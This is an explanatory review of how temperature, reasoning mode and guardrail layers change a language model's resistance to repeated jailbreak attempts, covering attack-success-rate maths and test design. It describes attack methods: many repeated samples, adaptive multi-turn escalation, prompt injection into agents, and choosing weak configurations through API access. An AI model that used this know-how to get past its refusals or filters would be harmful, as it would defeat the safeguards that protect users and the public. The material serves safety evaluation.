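# How Temperature, Reasoning Mode and Guardrail Settings Change a Language Model's Resistance to Repeated Attack

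## The settings and the attacks

A large language model's resistance to attack is how reliably it keeps refusing harmful requests while someone tries to talk or trick it into helping. Developers build most of that resistance during training, which sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The rest depends partly on inference-time settings, which someone chooses when running the trained model and which don't change its weights.

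In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) ran the same set of multi-turn attacks on xAI's model Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and with it on. Turning reasoning on lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 88% to 43%. They tested the model without the instructions and content filters that usually surround a commercial product, so those protections don't explain any of the difference. Besides turning reasoning on or off, an operator can often choose how randomly the model picks its words and how strict its filters are.

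### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$, or logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, after the temperature $T$ has divided each of them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the formula gives $p_a/p_b = e^{(z_a - z_b)/T}$, so temperature divides the gap between their scores. A higher temperature shrinks the gap and makes unlikely tokens more likely.

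Suppose a harmful request leaves only two plausible openings, one that begins a refusal (score 4) and one that begins an answer (score 1). The model starts to answer 4.7% of the time at a temperature of 1, 0.25% of the time at 0.5, and 18% of the time at 2. Refusal remains the more likely opening at all three settings because temperature never changes the order of the scores. But if an attacker finds wording that gives the answer the higher score, raising the temperature makes a refusal more likely. Whether a higher temperature weakens a model therefore depends on which opening scores higher on the test prompts, and the formula alone can't determine that. The formula does predict that a higher temperature will produce more decision flips, cases where the model refuses a prompt in one run and answers the identical prompt in another.

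Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling one at random. Documentation usually calls this temperature 0 because the top token's probability approaches 1 as $T$ falls towards zero, although the formula is undefined at zero itself. A greedy model should give the same answer every time it receives the same prompt. But servers that process many requests together can round their sums slightly differently from run to run, which can change the chosen token when the top scores are nearly equal.

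Two other settings remove the least likely tokens from the list. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, adds up the tokens' probabilities, starting with the most likely, and discards every token after the total reaches $p$. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. AWS's *Request and Response*, a reference page for Claude models on Amazon's cloud, gives a default top-p of 0.999 and leaves top-k off. It also advises developers to change temperature or top-p but never both, and the two-token example shows why their combined effect is hard to interpret. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, only the refusal token is kept, so the chance of an answer falls from 4.7% to zero. At temperature 2, the refusal token's probability is below 0.9, so the answering token is kept too and has its full 18% chance (assuming that the software applies temperature first, as most does).

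The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. Changing the seed gives a new sample from the same probability distribution. Reusing it, with everything else held constant, repeats the same draws, so testing with only one seed gives only one sample.

### Reasoning mode and reasoning effort

In reasoning mode, which some developers call thinking mode, a model writes a chain of reasoning before its answer. The reasoning consists of ordinary tokens, and the model conditions its answer on them. This reasoning may help the model recognise a disguised request, but it could also help it work out how to comply. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

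Reasoning effort is how much reasoning text a model may write or is instructed to write. Developers have expressed it as a token budget or a named level. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a token budget. Its successor rejects one, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, and supports only "adaptive" thinking, in which the model determines when to reason and for how long. GPT-5.2 uses named levels, which OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* describes as controlling the number of reasoning tokens generated before the response. The lowest level, "none", was the default.

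Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that the same named effort level can produce different amounts of thinking in different models, and that the level also changes how many tool calls a model makes. At "high" and above, Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply, even to a greeting. At "medium" and above, a written instruction to answer without deliberating did not stop it from thinking in Anthropic's tests. So "high effort" in one model's test results cannot be treated as equivalent to "high effort" in another's, and a prompt that asks for no reasoning is a poor substitute for a setting that turns reasoning off.

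Turning on reasoning can also mean switching to a different model. Some developers offer one set of weights that can run with or without reasoning, while others train two models separately and sell them under a family name. If the weights are the same, a change in resistance must come from the switch and whatever else the provider changes with it. If the models were trained separately, the change may come from different safety training, and reasoning may have little to do with it. A fixed-weights comparison changes one setting and keeps the weights identical.

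Product names do not show whether a model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes use different weights or the same weights with a different setting. Oracle's cloud hosting page for the model, *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast*, lists the two modes as separate models, each with its own name. Conley and Chang describe the choice between them as a single configuration flag. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a host can give one set of weights two names.

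### Guardrails as layers

A guardrail is a filter, classifier or safety instruction placed around a model, separate from the refusals the model learned in training. Products commonly combine several guardrails, and "level" means something different for each one.

The system prompt is text that the application builder puts before each conversation, and it may tell the model what to decline. This setting varies by wording, from no safety instruction to a long and restrictive one, with no natural scale in between.

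An input filter examines the request before the model answers. Typically, a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories) gives the request a risk score, and the system blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. The filter's level is defined by that threshold and the list of subjects the classifier covers. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent requests. An output filter checks the model's response in the same way, but its timing also matters. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that its classifiers can stop a response before any output or partway through. It tells application builders to discard a partial answer, but an attacker reading the stream has no reason to do so.

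Rerouting sends a blocked request to another model. The setting determines whether rerouting is on and which models can serve as substitutes. On Anthropic's own interface, a builder can accept a recommended substitute or name up to three. Once a conversation has fallen back, later requests that allow rerouting go straight to the substitute for about an hour, although the company does not guarantee this. In a multi-turn attack, the opening turns may therefore reach one model and the rest a different one, so a single figure reported for "the model" may combine results from both. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), leaves rerouting off unless the tester names the fallback models.

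It therefore matters which layer stopped an attack, because only refusals that the model writes itself reflect its own training. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes these refusals, which appear as ordinary text, from a classifier's refusals, which carry a special stop code, and from errors for invalid input. Guardrails can also vary by customer. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, those two models have the same capabilities but different safety classifiers, and only approved customers can use Mythos.

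### Three forms of sustained pressure

A jailbreak is an input or conversation meant to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse. Attackers seldom stop at one try. Sustained adversarial pressure is an attack that uses many attempts, many conversation turns, or both, and it takes three main forms.

Repetition is the simplest attack. The attacker sends the same request, or trivial variants of it, until the model complies. This exploits the randomness of sampling. At ordinary temperatures, even a small chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts, but under greedy decoding an exact repeat gains almost nothing. Providers can make repetition more expensive by charging for refused requests. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those in biology, and says it does so to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

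In a multi-turn attack, the attacker reads each reply and adapts the next message, for instance by adopting a persona, reframing a request that the model has just refused, splitting a task into harmless-looking parts or escalating in small steps. Conley and Chang built their multi-turn tests from strategies like these. Such attacks do not depend on lucky sampling and can succeed at temperature 0, because each turn changes the text that the model conditions on and therefore its token scores. They are also harder for filters to catch, since no single message has to look dangerous.

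In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a file, to try to divert it from its user's task. The usual target is an agent, a model that uses tools and acts over many steps. An agent can face repeated attacks because the attacker can plant text in many places, and the agent may read such text at many points in one job. The attacker usually cannot see or choose the agent's settings, whereas in a jailbreak the attacker often chooses them.

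### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks in a test that a judge, either a person or another model, marks as successful. It is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attack.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on the unit counted. If ten conversations have five attempts each, and six of them contain exactly one success while the other four contain none, the ASR is 12% by attempt (6 out of 50) and 60% by conversation (6 out of 10). Tests of agents often use a third unit, the scenario, and record whether the agent carried out the planted instruction at any point in a task. No single unit is correct. An attempt-level rate describes the model's behaviour at one moment, while a conversation-level rate is closer to the success rate of an attacker who keeps trying.

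Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests use different units. In the single-turn test, each of the 2,006 prompts per model is one attack. In the multi-turn test, 6,986 attacks across all fifteen models were spread over 1,456 conversations, about 4.8 per conversation. The 43% for Grok with reasoning on is therefore a share of attacks. The share of conversations with at least one successful attack would probably be higher.

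### Who controls the settings

Four parties share these choices: the developer that trained the model, the cloud host or gateway that serves it, the builder of an application that uses it, and the person using that application. They usually divide the choices as follows.

| Setting | Developer | Host or gateway | Application builder | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-p | Decides whether the model accepts them | May set ranges and defaults, or ignore the values | Picks a value where one is possible | Rarely sees them |
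| Reasoning mode and effort | Sets the permitted levels and the default | May list modes as separate models | Picks a level, sometimes per message | May choose a mode from a menu |
| System prompt | Writes one for its own apps | Seldom involved | Writes it | May add preferences |
| Input and output filters | Trains and tunes its own classifiers | May add filters | May add filters | No control |
| Rerouting | Lists the permitted substitutes | May or may not support it | Turns it on and names models | Can sometimes opt in |

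Anyone with an API key, which lets software send requests directly to the model, counts as an application builder, so an attacker with a key can pick the weakest configuration the developer permits. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, whoever runs the model controls every setting in the table.

Developers have recently been restricting these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells builders to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Thinking is always on for these models, and a request to disable it returns an error. The remaining setting is effort, which has five levels from "low" to "max". The older Claude Opus 5 has the same sampling restrictions but can run with thinking off if effort is "high" or lower. Default effort also differs between models. It is "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5 and "high" on Fable 5.2.

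OpenAI ties its reasoning settings to its sampling settings. Its *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, dropped support for both the "none" effort level and custom values for temperature and top-p. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists three models in the family that still allow "none" (GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) and tells builders to remove temperature and top-p from any request with reasoning on. Nobody outside the company can therefore vary the temperature while these models reason. Anyone who turns reasoning off to study its effect can set the temperature again, and needs to keep it constant.

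Oracle still offers a temperature between 0 and 2 on Grok 4.1 Fast. When a model does not support the setting, the result depends on how the request is sent. One developer who tried a temperature of 0.1 on GPT-5 nano got an error because the model accepted only the default value of 1, as reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature for Claude Sonnet 5 without any warning, and the request still succeeds, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A researcher who swept the temperature from 0 to 1 through OpenRouter would get a full set of results but find no effect, because every test would have run at the same setting.

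## What probability predicts about repeated attempts

Suppose an attacker sends a model the same harmful request many times, starting a fresh conversation each time, and each try succeeds with probability $p$. A single try fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the others, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

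$$P(\text{success within } k \text{ tries}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

While $kp$ is small, the chance of at least one success is close to $kp$, so doubling the number of tries roughly doubles the risk. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a 1% chance of success per try, which becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 tries. They also sent Llama 2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests, each 100 times in its original wording. A judge model found at least one success on half of the requests, while a simple check for missing refusal phrases found one on all of them.

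A judge's mistakes accumulate the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies, it will report a success on 39% of requests after 100 tries each, even if the model never complied.

### Temperature and the score gap

If the refusal leads by 4 instead of 3 in the earlier example with two plausible openings, a refusal and an answer, the chance of an answer is $1/(1+e^{4/T})$. That is 1.8% at a temperature of 1 and 0.034% at 0.5. Someone who tried each setting once would probably see two refusals. Over 100 tries, the chance of at least one answer is about 84% at the higher temperature and 3.3% at the lower one. The attacker needs 39 tries for an even chance of success at a temperature of 1 and about 2,070 at 0.5.

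Once the attacker has found wording that favours the answer over a refusal, lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to answer. If the answer's logit is 1 higher than the refusal's, the model answers 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. The difference hardly matters to a persistent attacker, who succeeds within three tries at least 98% of the time at either setting. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the model would answer every time. Temperature 0 therefore does not guarantee refusal, and Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, recorded failures at that setting too.

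*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) proposes a related formula, $p = e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}$. The barrier $\alpha$ is specific to the request, and a second barrier, $\eta$, changes with each random alteration of the prompt. Since $\eta$ is never negative, raising the temperature never lowers $p$. The formula therefore leaves out the case in which the answer is more likely than a refusal and a lower temperature helps the attacker.

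### Why the opening words matter

The two-option example reduces a reply to one decision, whereas a real reply takes hundreds of token choices. The simplification is still useful because the first few tokens can largely determine whether the model refuses. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened 97% with "I am unable".

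Qi and colleagues then took the base versions of these model families, which had no safety training, and forced each reply to begin with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2% for Llama and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. A reply that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, even when the model has never been trained to refuse. When they compared the chat models with their base versions, they found that safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. If random sampling produced a different opening, safety training would do little to return the reply to a refusal.

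Later work has found more resistance beyond the opening of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signals of harm grow clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, although they show up mainly when a tester inserts the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between positions 20 and 100 of the reply.

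A model that can start to answer a harmful request and then refuse partway through has a lower $p$ than the rate at which it starts to answer. If it starts to answer in 1.8% of tries but refuses partway through two thirds of those replies, $p$ is 0.6%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 tries falls from 84% to 45%.

### When requests differ in difficulty

A test set contains many prompts, each with its own probability $p_i$. With one success enough to count a prompt as broken, the expected ASR by prompt after $k$ tries on each of $n$ prompts is one minus the average chance that every try fails:

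$$\text{ASR}@k = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k$$

The table applies this formula to four invented prompts.

| Chance per try | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries | After 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Average: 2.8% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

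Putting the average chance of 2.8% into the simple formula would give 94% after 100 tries, more than twice the correct figure. The easiest prompt accounts for nine tenths of first-try successes but adds nothing after the first hundred tries. At any large $k$, further growth comes from prompts with $p$ near $1/k$, and there may be only a few of them, because prompts with $p$ far above $1/k$ have almost certainly succeeded already and those with $p$ far below it almost certainly haven't.

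Real failures are spread just as unevenly across prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports 25 replies from a Qwen2.5-7B model, given no safety instruction, to each of 313 harmful prompts. The judge marked 466 of the 7,825 replies as failures, or 6%. If every reply had carried a 6% risk of failure, about 246 prompts would have produced at least one failure, but only 50 did.

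Sampling more replies per query reveals much rarer failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 unaltered harmful queries at a temperature of 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the queries, compared with 1.6% under greedy decoding. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 18% and 0.3%.

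Small changes in wording can also change $p$ substantially. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each query 25 times without trying to make it a more effective attack. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful paraphrase. Rewording a request may therefore help an attacker more than repeating it.

Differences between prompts can also hide the effect of a setting. A hypothetical test might have 90 requests on which refusal leads by 4 and 10 on which the answer leads by 1. With one try per request, the expected ASR is 8.9% at a temperature of 1 and 8.8% at 0.5, so temperature appears to make no difference. With 100 tries per request, the expected ASR is 85% at a temperature of 1 and 13% at 0.5.

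Rankings of attacks can reverse in the same way. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that did worse on a single try was ahead by the fifteenth try.

### Adding a guardrail

Now put a filter around the model, and let its miss rate $m$ be the share of attacks that it fails to block. An attack succeeds only if the model complies and the filter misses it:

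$$P(\text{success}) = p \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{model complies})$$

The second factor equals $m$ only if the two layers fail independently. In that case, a model with $p$ = 2% and a filter with $m$ = 10% together let through 0.2% of attempts, and the filter lowers the chance of at least one success in 100 tries from 87% to 18%.

Shared blind spots can undo most of that gain. Suppose one attempt in ten uses a disguise that works on both layers. On those attempts, the model complies 20% of the time and the filter misses 82% of the time. On the other nine, the model never complies and the filter misses 2% of the time. Overall, the model still complies 2% of the time and the filter still misses 10% of the time, but 1.64% of attempts now succeed, about eight times the independent figure. Over 100 tries, the attacker has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with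 87% with no filter. In general, the success rate per attempt is $pm$ plus the covariance of the two layers' failure rates across attempts, which measures how much those rates rise and fall together.

There is only indirect evidence of how much real layers of defence share weaknesses. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) attacked several models with thousands of randomly altered versions of each request and ranked the requests by how many tries each took to succeed. The rankings from different models usually had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, so requests that were easy on one model tended to be easy on the others. Correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5 for a Llama model with a different type of defence, circuit breaking. These comparisons involved no separate filter, but they suggest that a guardrail built similarly to the model it protects will share more of its weaknesses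 than one built differently.

The chance of success also depends on whether the filter makes a new decision on each try. An input filter normally gives an identical request the same score every time, so exact repeats are either all blocked or all let through. With the independent rates above, the chance of success over 100 exact repeats is $m$ times 87%, or 8.7%, about half of the 18% that the usual formula gives. An attacker who rewords the request gets a new decision from the input filter, and an output filter checks new text whenever the model writes a different reply.

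### Why turns are not independent tries

Since each reply in a multi-turn attack becomes context for the next, the chance of success can change from turn to turn. Let $h_t$ be that chance at turn $t$, given everything said so far and no success yet. In a particular conversation, the chance of success within $n$ turns is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)$$

This has the same form as the earlier formula, except that the value of $h_t$ at the first turn no longer determines its later values. If $h_t$ starts at 2% and stays there, the chance of success within five turns is 9.6%, the same as for five independent tries. If it starts at 2% and doubles at every turn because the attacker builds on each reply, the chance is 51%. If it instead halves at every turn because earlier refusals make later ones more likely, the chance is 3.8%.

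In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explicitly state that their forecasting method does not cover attacks that adapt to the model's earlier replies. Angell and colleagues tested only single turns, but they outline an extension to conversations, which would need a simulated user to respond to the model at each turn.

Whole conversations can count as independent tries if each starts from a blank context and the attacker doesn't use what earlier ones revealed. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents, repeats complete runs in this way and counts a test case as failed if any run ends in unsafe completion. Many of the vulnerable cases failed within the first few runs, while a smaller group took longer, as we would expect if $p$ differs between cases. The benchmark separately records how often an agent refuses at first and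 then completes the harmful task in the same run.

### Forecasting many tries from few

Running thousands of tries per prompt takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from a smaller test. The obvious method, putting each prompt's success rate over 100 tries into the formula, can miss prompts that rarely succeed. A prompt with a true $p$ of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 tries. The method would then predict zero risk for any number of tries, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is more than 99%.

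Feng and colleagues measured this error on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks and two models. When they used the obvious method to forecast the results of 1,000 tries from 100, their forecasts were off by an average of 12.04 percentage points. They reduced the error to 1.66 points by estimating the spread of $p$ across all the prompts together with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. This method treats a prompt with no successes as having a small, unknown risk.

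Hughes and colleagues had instead fitted a curve directly to the overall success rate. When they used the first 1,000 tries to predict the success rate after 10,000, their forecasts for text attacks were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points, and they were too low for the models with the highest final rates. Kazdan and colleagues found that this kind of curve fitting failed with small samples and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They also used a Beta distribution, and devoted more of their tries to the hardest prompts, which matter most at large $k$.

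The fitted curve was a power law, in which the failure rate falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$ for some constant $b$, even though $(1-p)^k$ falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the failure rate on each prompt does fall exponentially, but that averaging across prompts can produce a power law if enough of them have a $p$ close to zero. Llama 3 8B had no such group of very hard prompts, and its overall success rate rose faster than a power law predicts.

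Biroli argues that the power law is only an approximation, because $b$ rises with the number of tries. If so, a curve fitted to a small test will tend to underestimate success at large $k$, as Hughes and colleagues' forecasts did. Biroli's own model, fitted to at most 100 altered versions of each prompt, predicted the results for 10,000.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how dangerous the worst query is likely to be when a model receives many different ones. That risk depends mostly on the most vulnerable queries, so they fitted a line to the ten highest risk scores in a small test and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which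 takes less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer. They did not test attackers who adapt, or cases in which later queries differ in kind from earlier ones.

Most of these forecasts apply only to the setting at which the tester collected the data, since changing the temperature changes every $p$. Biroli's model is an exception because its formula includes temperature. In tests on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the model was fitted at one temperature and also predicted success rates at others.

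## How to test the effect of one setting

A fixed-weights comparison should change only one setting, but in practice other things often change too, such as the number of tries, the wording of the attack or the accuracy of the judge. Small details can matter as much as the setting itself. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable choices of chat template, token filter and number format. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and removing the system message lowered it to 47%.

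### Matched pairs

The simplest design sends every request to the model under both settings and compares the outcomes request by request. Suppose 30% of 200 requests succeed at one setting and 20% at the other. If the tester treats these as two separate samples, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 18.4. If the tester instead matches each request's two outcomes, and finds that 24 requests succeeded only at the first setting and 4 only at the second, the interval narrows to 5 to 15. Separate samples would need nearly three times as many requests to reach the same precision.

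Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for two models, $A$ and $B$, that answer the same $n$ questions. It works equally well for two settings of one model:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B) = \frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}$$

The covariance is usually positive, because requests that are hard at one setting tend to be hard at the other.

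Two runs can differ by chance even when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran a null test in which fine-tuned versions of open-weight models, one of them with reasoning both on and off, answered every question twice. The true difference between two samples from an unchanged version is zero. On one set of questions, the 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, about what chance predicts.

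Kaplan also calculated the smallest difference that each comparison would detect 80% of the time. With 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, that difference was about 3 points with reasoning on and at least 6.5 with reasoning off, where the answers varied more. With 35 harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so "no significant difference" on that set could hide a large effect. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many questions. Results for the same model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is a reason to run both settings on the same server.

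### Repeated samples and full grids

Sampling several replies per request, each with a different random seed, reduces the noise from any single draw. By Miller's formulas, if the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, sampling four replies per request instead of one halves the variance of the average score, and sampling more can reduce it by at most two thirds in total. The remaining variance comes from the choice of requests, and only testing more requests will reduce it.

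Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In the same example, greedy decoding turns each request's chance of success into 0 or 1, which leaves the variance as high as with one random reply, and the tester can't reduce it by averaging repeated replies. Commercial models may also be inconsistent at temperature 0. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts, ten times each, to two commercial models at that temperature. Replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

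A matched pair measures the effect of one change while the other settings stay at a single set of values, so it cannot show whether temperature matters more with reasoning off than on. Testing that requires a full grid, in which the tester runs every combination of the chosen values. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) describes a grid of four models, several temperatures and five seeds, with 70,080 replies in total. The verdict from a single reply matched the verdict from the full set of samples 92.5% of the time.

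Testing a grid of settings also makes false alarms more likely. In 20 independent comparisons with no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one reaches the usual 5% significance level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every pair tested, including pairs a researcher might leave unreported.

The attack's settings can also be varied in a grid. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 configurations of one attack on Mistral-7B. The best configuration succeeded on 81% of requests and the average was 16%, but for every request at least one configuration succeeded. They recommend reporting all three figures. A model setting that blocks the best configuration may do little against an attacker who tries all 36. However, part of the gap between 81% and 100% may come from having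 36 tries instead of one.

### One try or many

Beyer and colleagues criticised the field for testing mostly with greedy decoding, although chatbots normally sample their replies. Such tests can miss a model's rarer failures, and an attack prompt that works under greedy decoding may fail when the model samples.

They also objected to comparing attacks that get one try with attacks that continue until something works. An attack with many tries has more chances to be scored as a success because of a lucky draw or a judge's error. It also sends many similar prompts, which providers may find easier to spot.

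Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this kind of mismatch in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. Huang's team reported an 89% success rate from varying the decoding settings, compared with 31% for a well-known attack that optimises the prompt. But they chose the best of 392 replies per request for the first figure and used a single reply per request for the second.

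Chouldechova and colleagues separated the effect of the settings from the effect of extra tries by sampling 49 replies to each of 100 prompts at each of 49 decoding settings. The single-try attack success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it slightly above zero on others. A tester who compared one reply at a low temperature with the best of 49 at a high one would mistake the effect of the extra tries for an effect of temperature.

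An attack also needs a baseline with the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2, and 83% succeeded at least once. That is close to the 88% another team reported for its best attack on the same prompts, although the teams used different judges. Some prompts were also mild enough that answering them would break no reasonable policy.

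### Scripted conversations and adaptive attackers

In a scripted multi-turn test, the model receives the same user messages in the same order at every setting, so any difference in outcome beyond chance comes from the setting, including its effects on the model's earlier replies. But the script continues even when the model's last reply has made the next message pointless, so the test can underestimate what a real attacker would achieve.

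When the attacker is adaptive, usually another language model, the conversations diverge, so the comparison measures the setting's effect over the whole conversation with that attacker. To isolate the effect at a particular turn, a tester can keep the conversation before that reply fixed and sample the reply at each setting.

The results of adaptive tests depend heavily on how long the attacker may continue. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests. Cutting the limit from 50 interactions to 10 and restricting retries and restarts lowered one attack's ASR on GPT-5 from 81% to 46%, while another's stayed at about 24%. Under the tighter limits, and with a success counted only when three judges agreed, the two attacks that wrote their messages during the conversation succeeded on 60% and 67% of requests to GPT-4o. The three that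 planned their messages in advance succeeded on 18% to 45%, though they could also revise a message after it failed.

### When the judge is wrong

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. The expected ASR is

$$\text{TPR}\,\alpha + \text{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose the true attack success rate (ASR) is 5% at two temperatures, and the judge detects 90% of real successes at both. If the higher temperature produces more garbled text, and this raises the judge's false-positive rate from 2% to 10%, the reported ASR rises from 6.4% to 14%. The model would look more than twice as vulnerable, although the true ASR had not changed.

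Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the choice of judge can matter. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the replies in three ways. A keyword check counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier scored replies for risk. The third judge, Qwen3-30B, assessed whether a reply was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

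Attacks that translated the request into less widely used languages scored 96% on the keyword check, 63% with the classifier and 2.7% with Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Qwen3 did not always give the lowest score. An attack based on fictional scenarios scored 0% with the classifier and 37% with Qwen3.

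They also sent repeated, unmodified requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. They scored the replies with the same keyword check, classifier and Qwen3 judge. With one reply per request, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% on all three. With 100 replies per request, it was 100% on the keyword check, 80% with the classifier and 50% with Qwen3, while an informal manual review put it at about 42%. Some of the replies that avoided refusal phrases were incoherent text containing words from the request.

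The last two figures are similar, which suggests that repetition produced real failures on many requests. But the manual review relied on one author's judgement, and the researchers did not check Qwen3 against independent labels. They also ran this experiment only once, on one model at one temperature, so it is better evidence about repetition and judging than about temperature.

Other comparisons with human labels give mixed results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judge models averaged only slightly better than chance against human labels. Another judge had already marked all the labelled replies as harmful, which excluded most obvious refusals, so the result applies mainly to difficult cases. For *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people checked 400 replies that a judge had marked as harmful. False positives often affected the results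 for repeated sampling less than those for single greedy replies, because most successful runs contained several harmful replies and so did not depend on one verdict.

A judge's errors also vary between models. Hughes and colleagues found false-positive rates of 1% for GPT-4o and 43% for a model with a circuit-breaking defence, using the same judge. A tester therefore needs to check a sample of replies by hand at each setting, because the judge's error rate could differ between settings and one overall accuracy figure would not show this.

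### Attacks tuned at another setting

Many attacks search for a prompt that works and then reuse it. If the search runs with reasoning off and the final test with reasoning on, a lower attack success rate may only mean that the prompt transfers badly. A fair test repeats the search at each setting with the same budget, or tests the prompts tuned at each setting under both settings.

*The Great Pretender* separates the search for attacks from the final evaluation. Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open-weight models, varying the temperatures of the target model and the judge in each stage. They also varied how consistently an attack had to succeed. In the final evaluation, a prompt counted as a success only if the judge returned a harmful verdict on all $k$ checks.

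| Change | Effect on ASR |
|---|---|
| Harmful verdicts required in the evaluation, from 1 to 10 | Falls by 12 to 24 points |
| Harmful verdicts required during the search, from 1 to 10 | Rises by 12 to 30 points |
| Judge's temperature in the evaluation, from 0 to 1 | Falls by 15 to 54 points |
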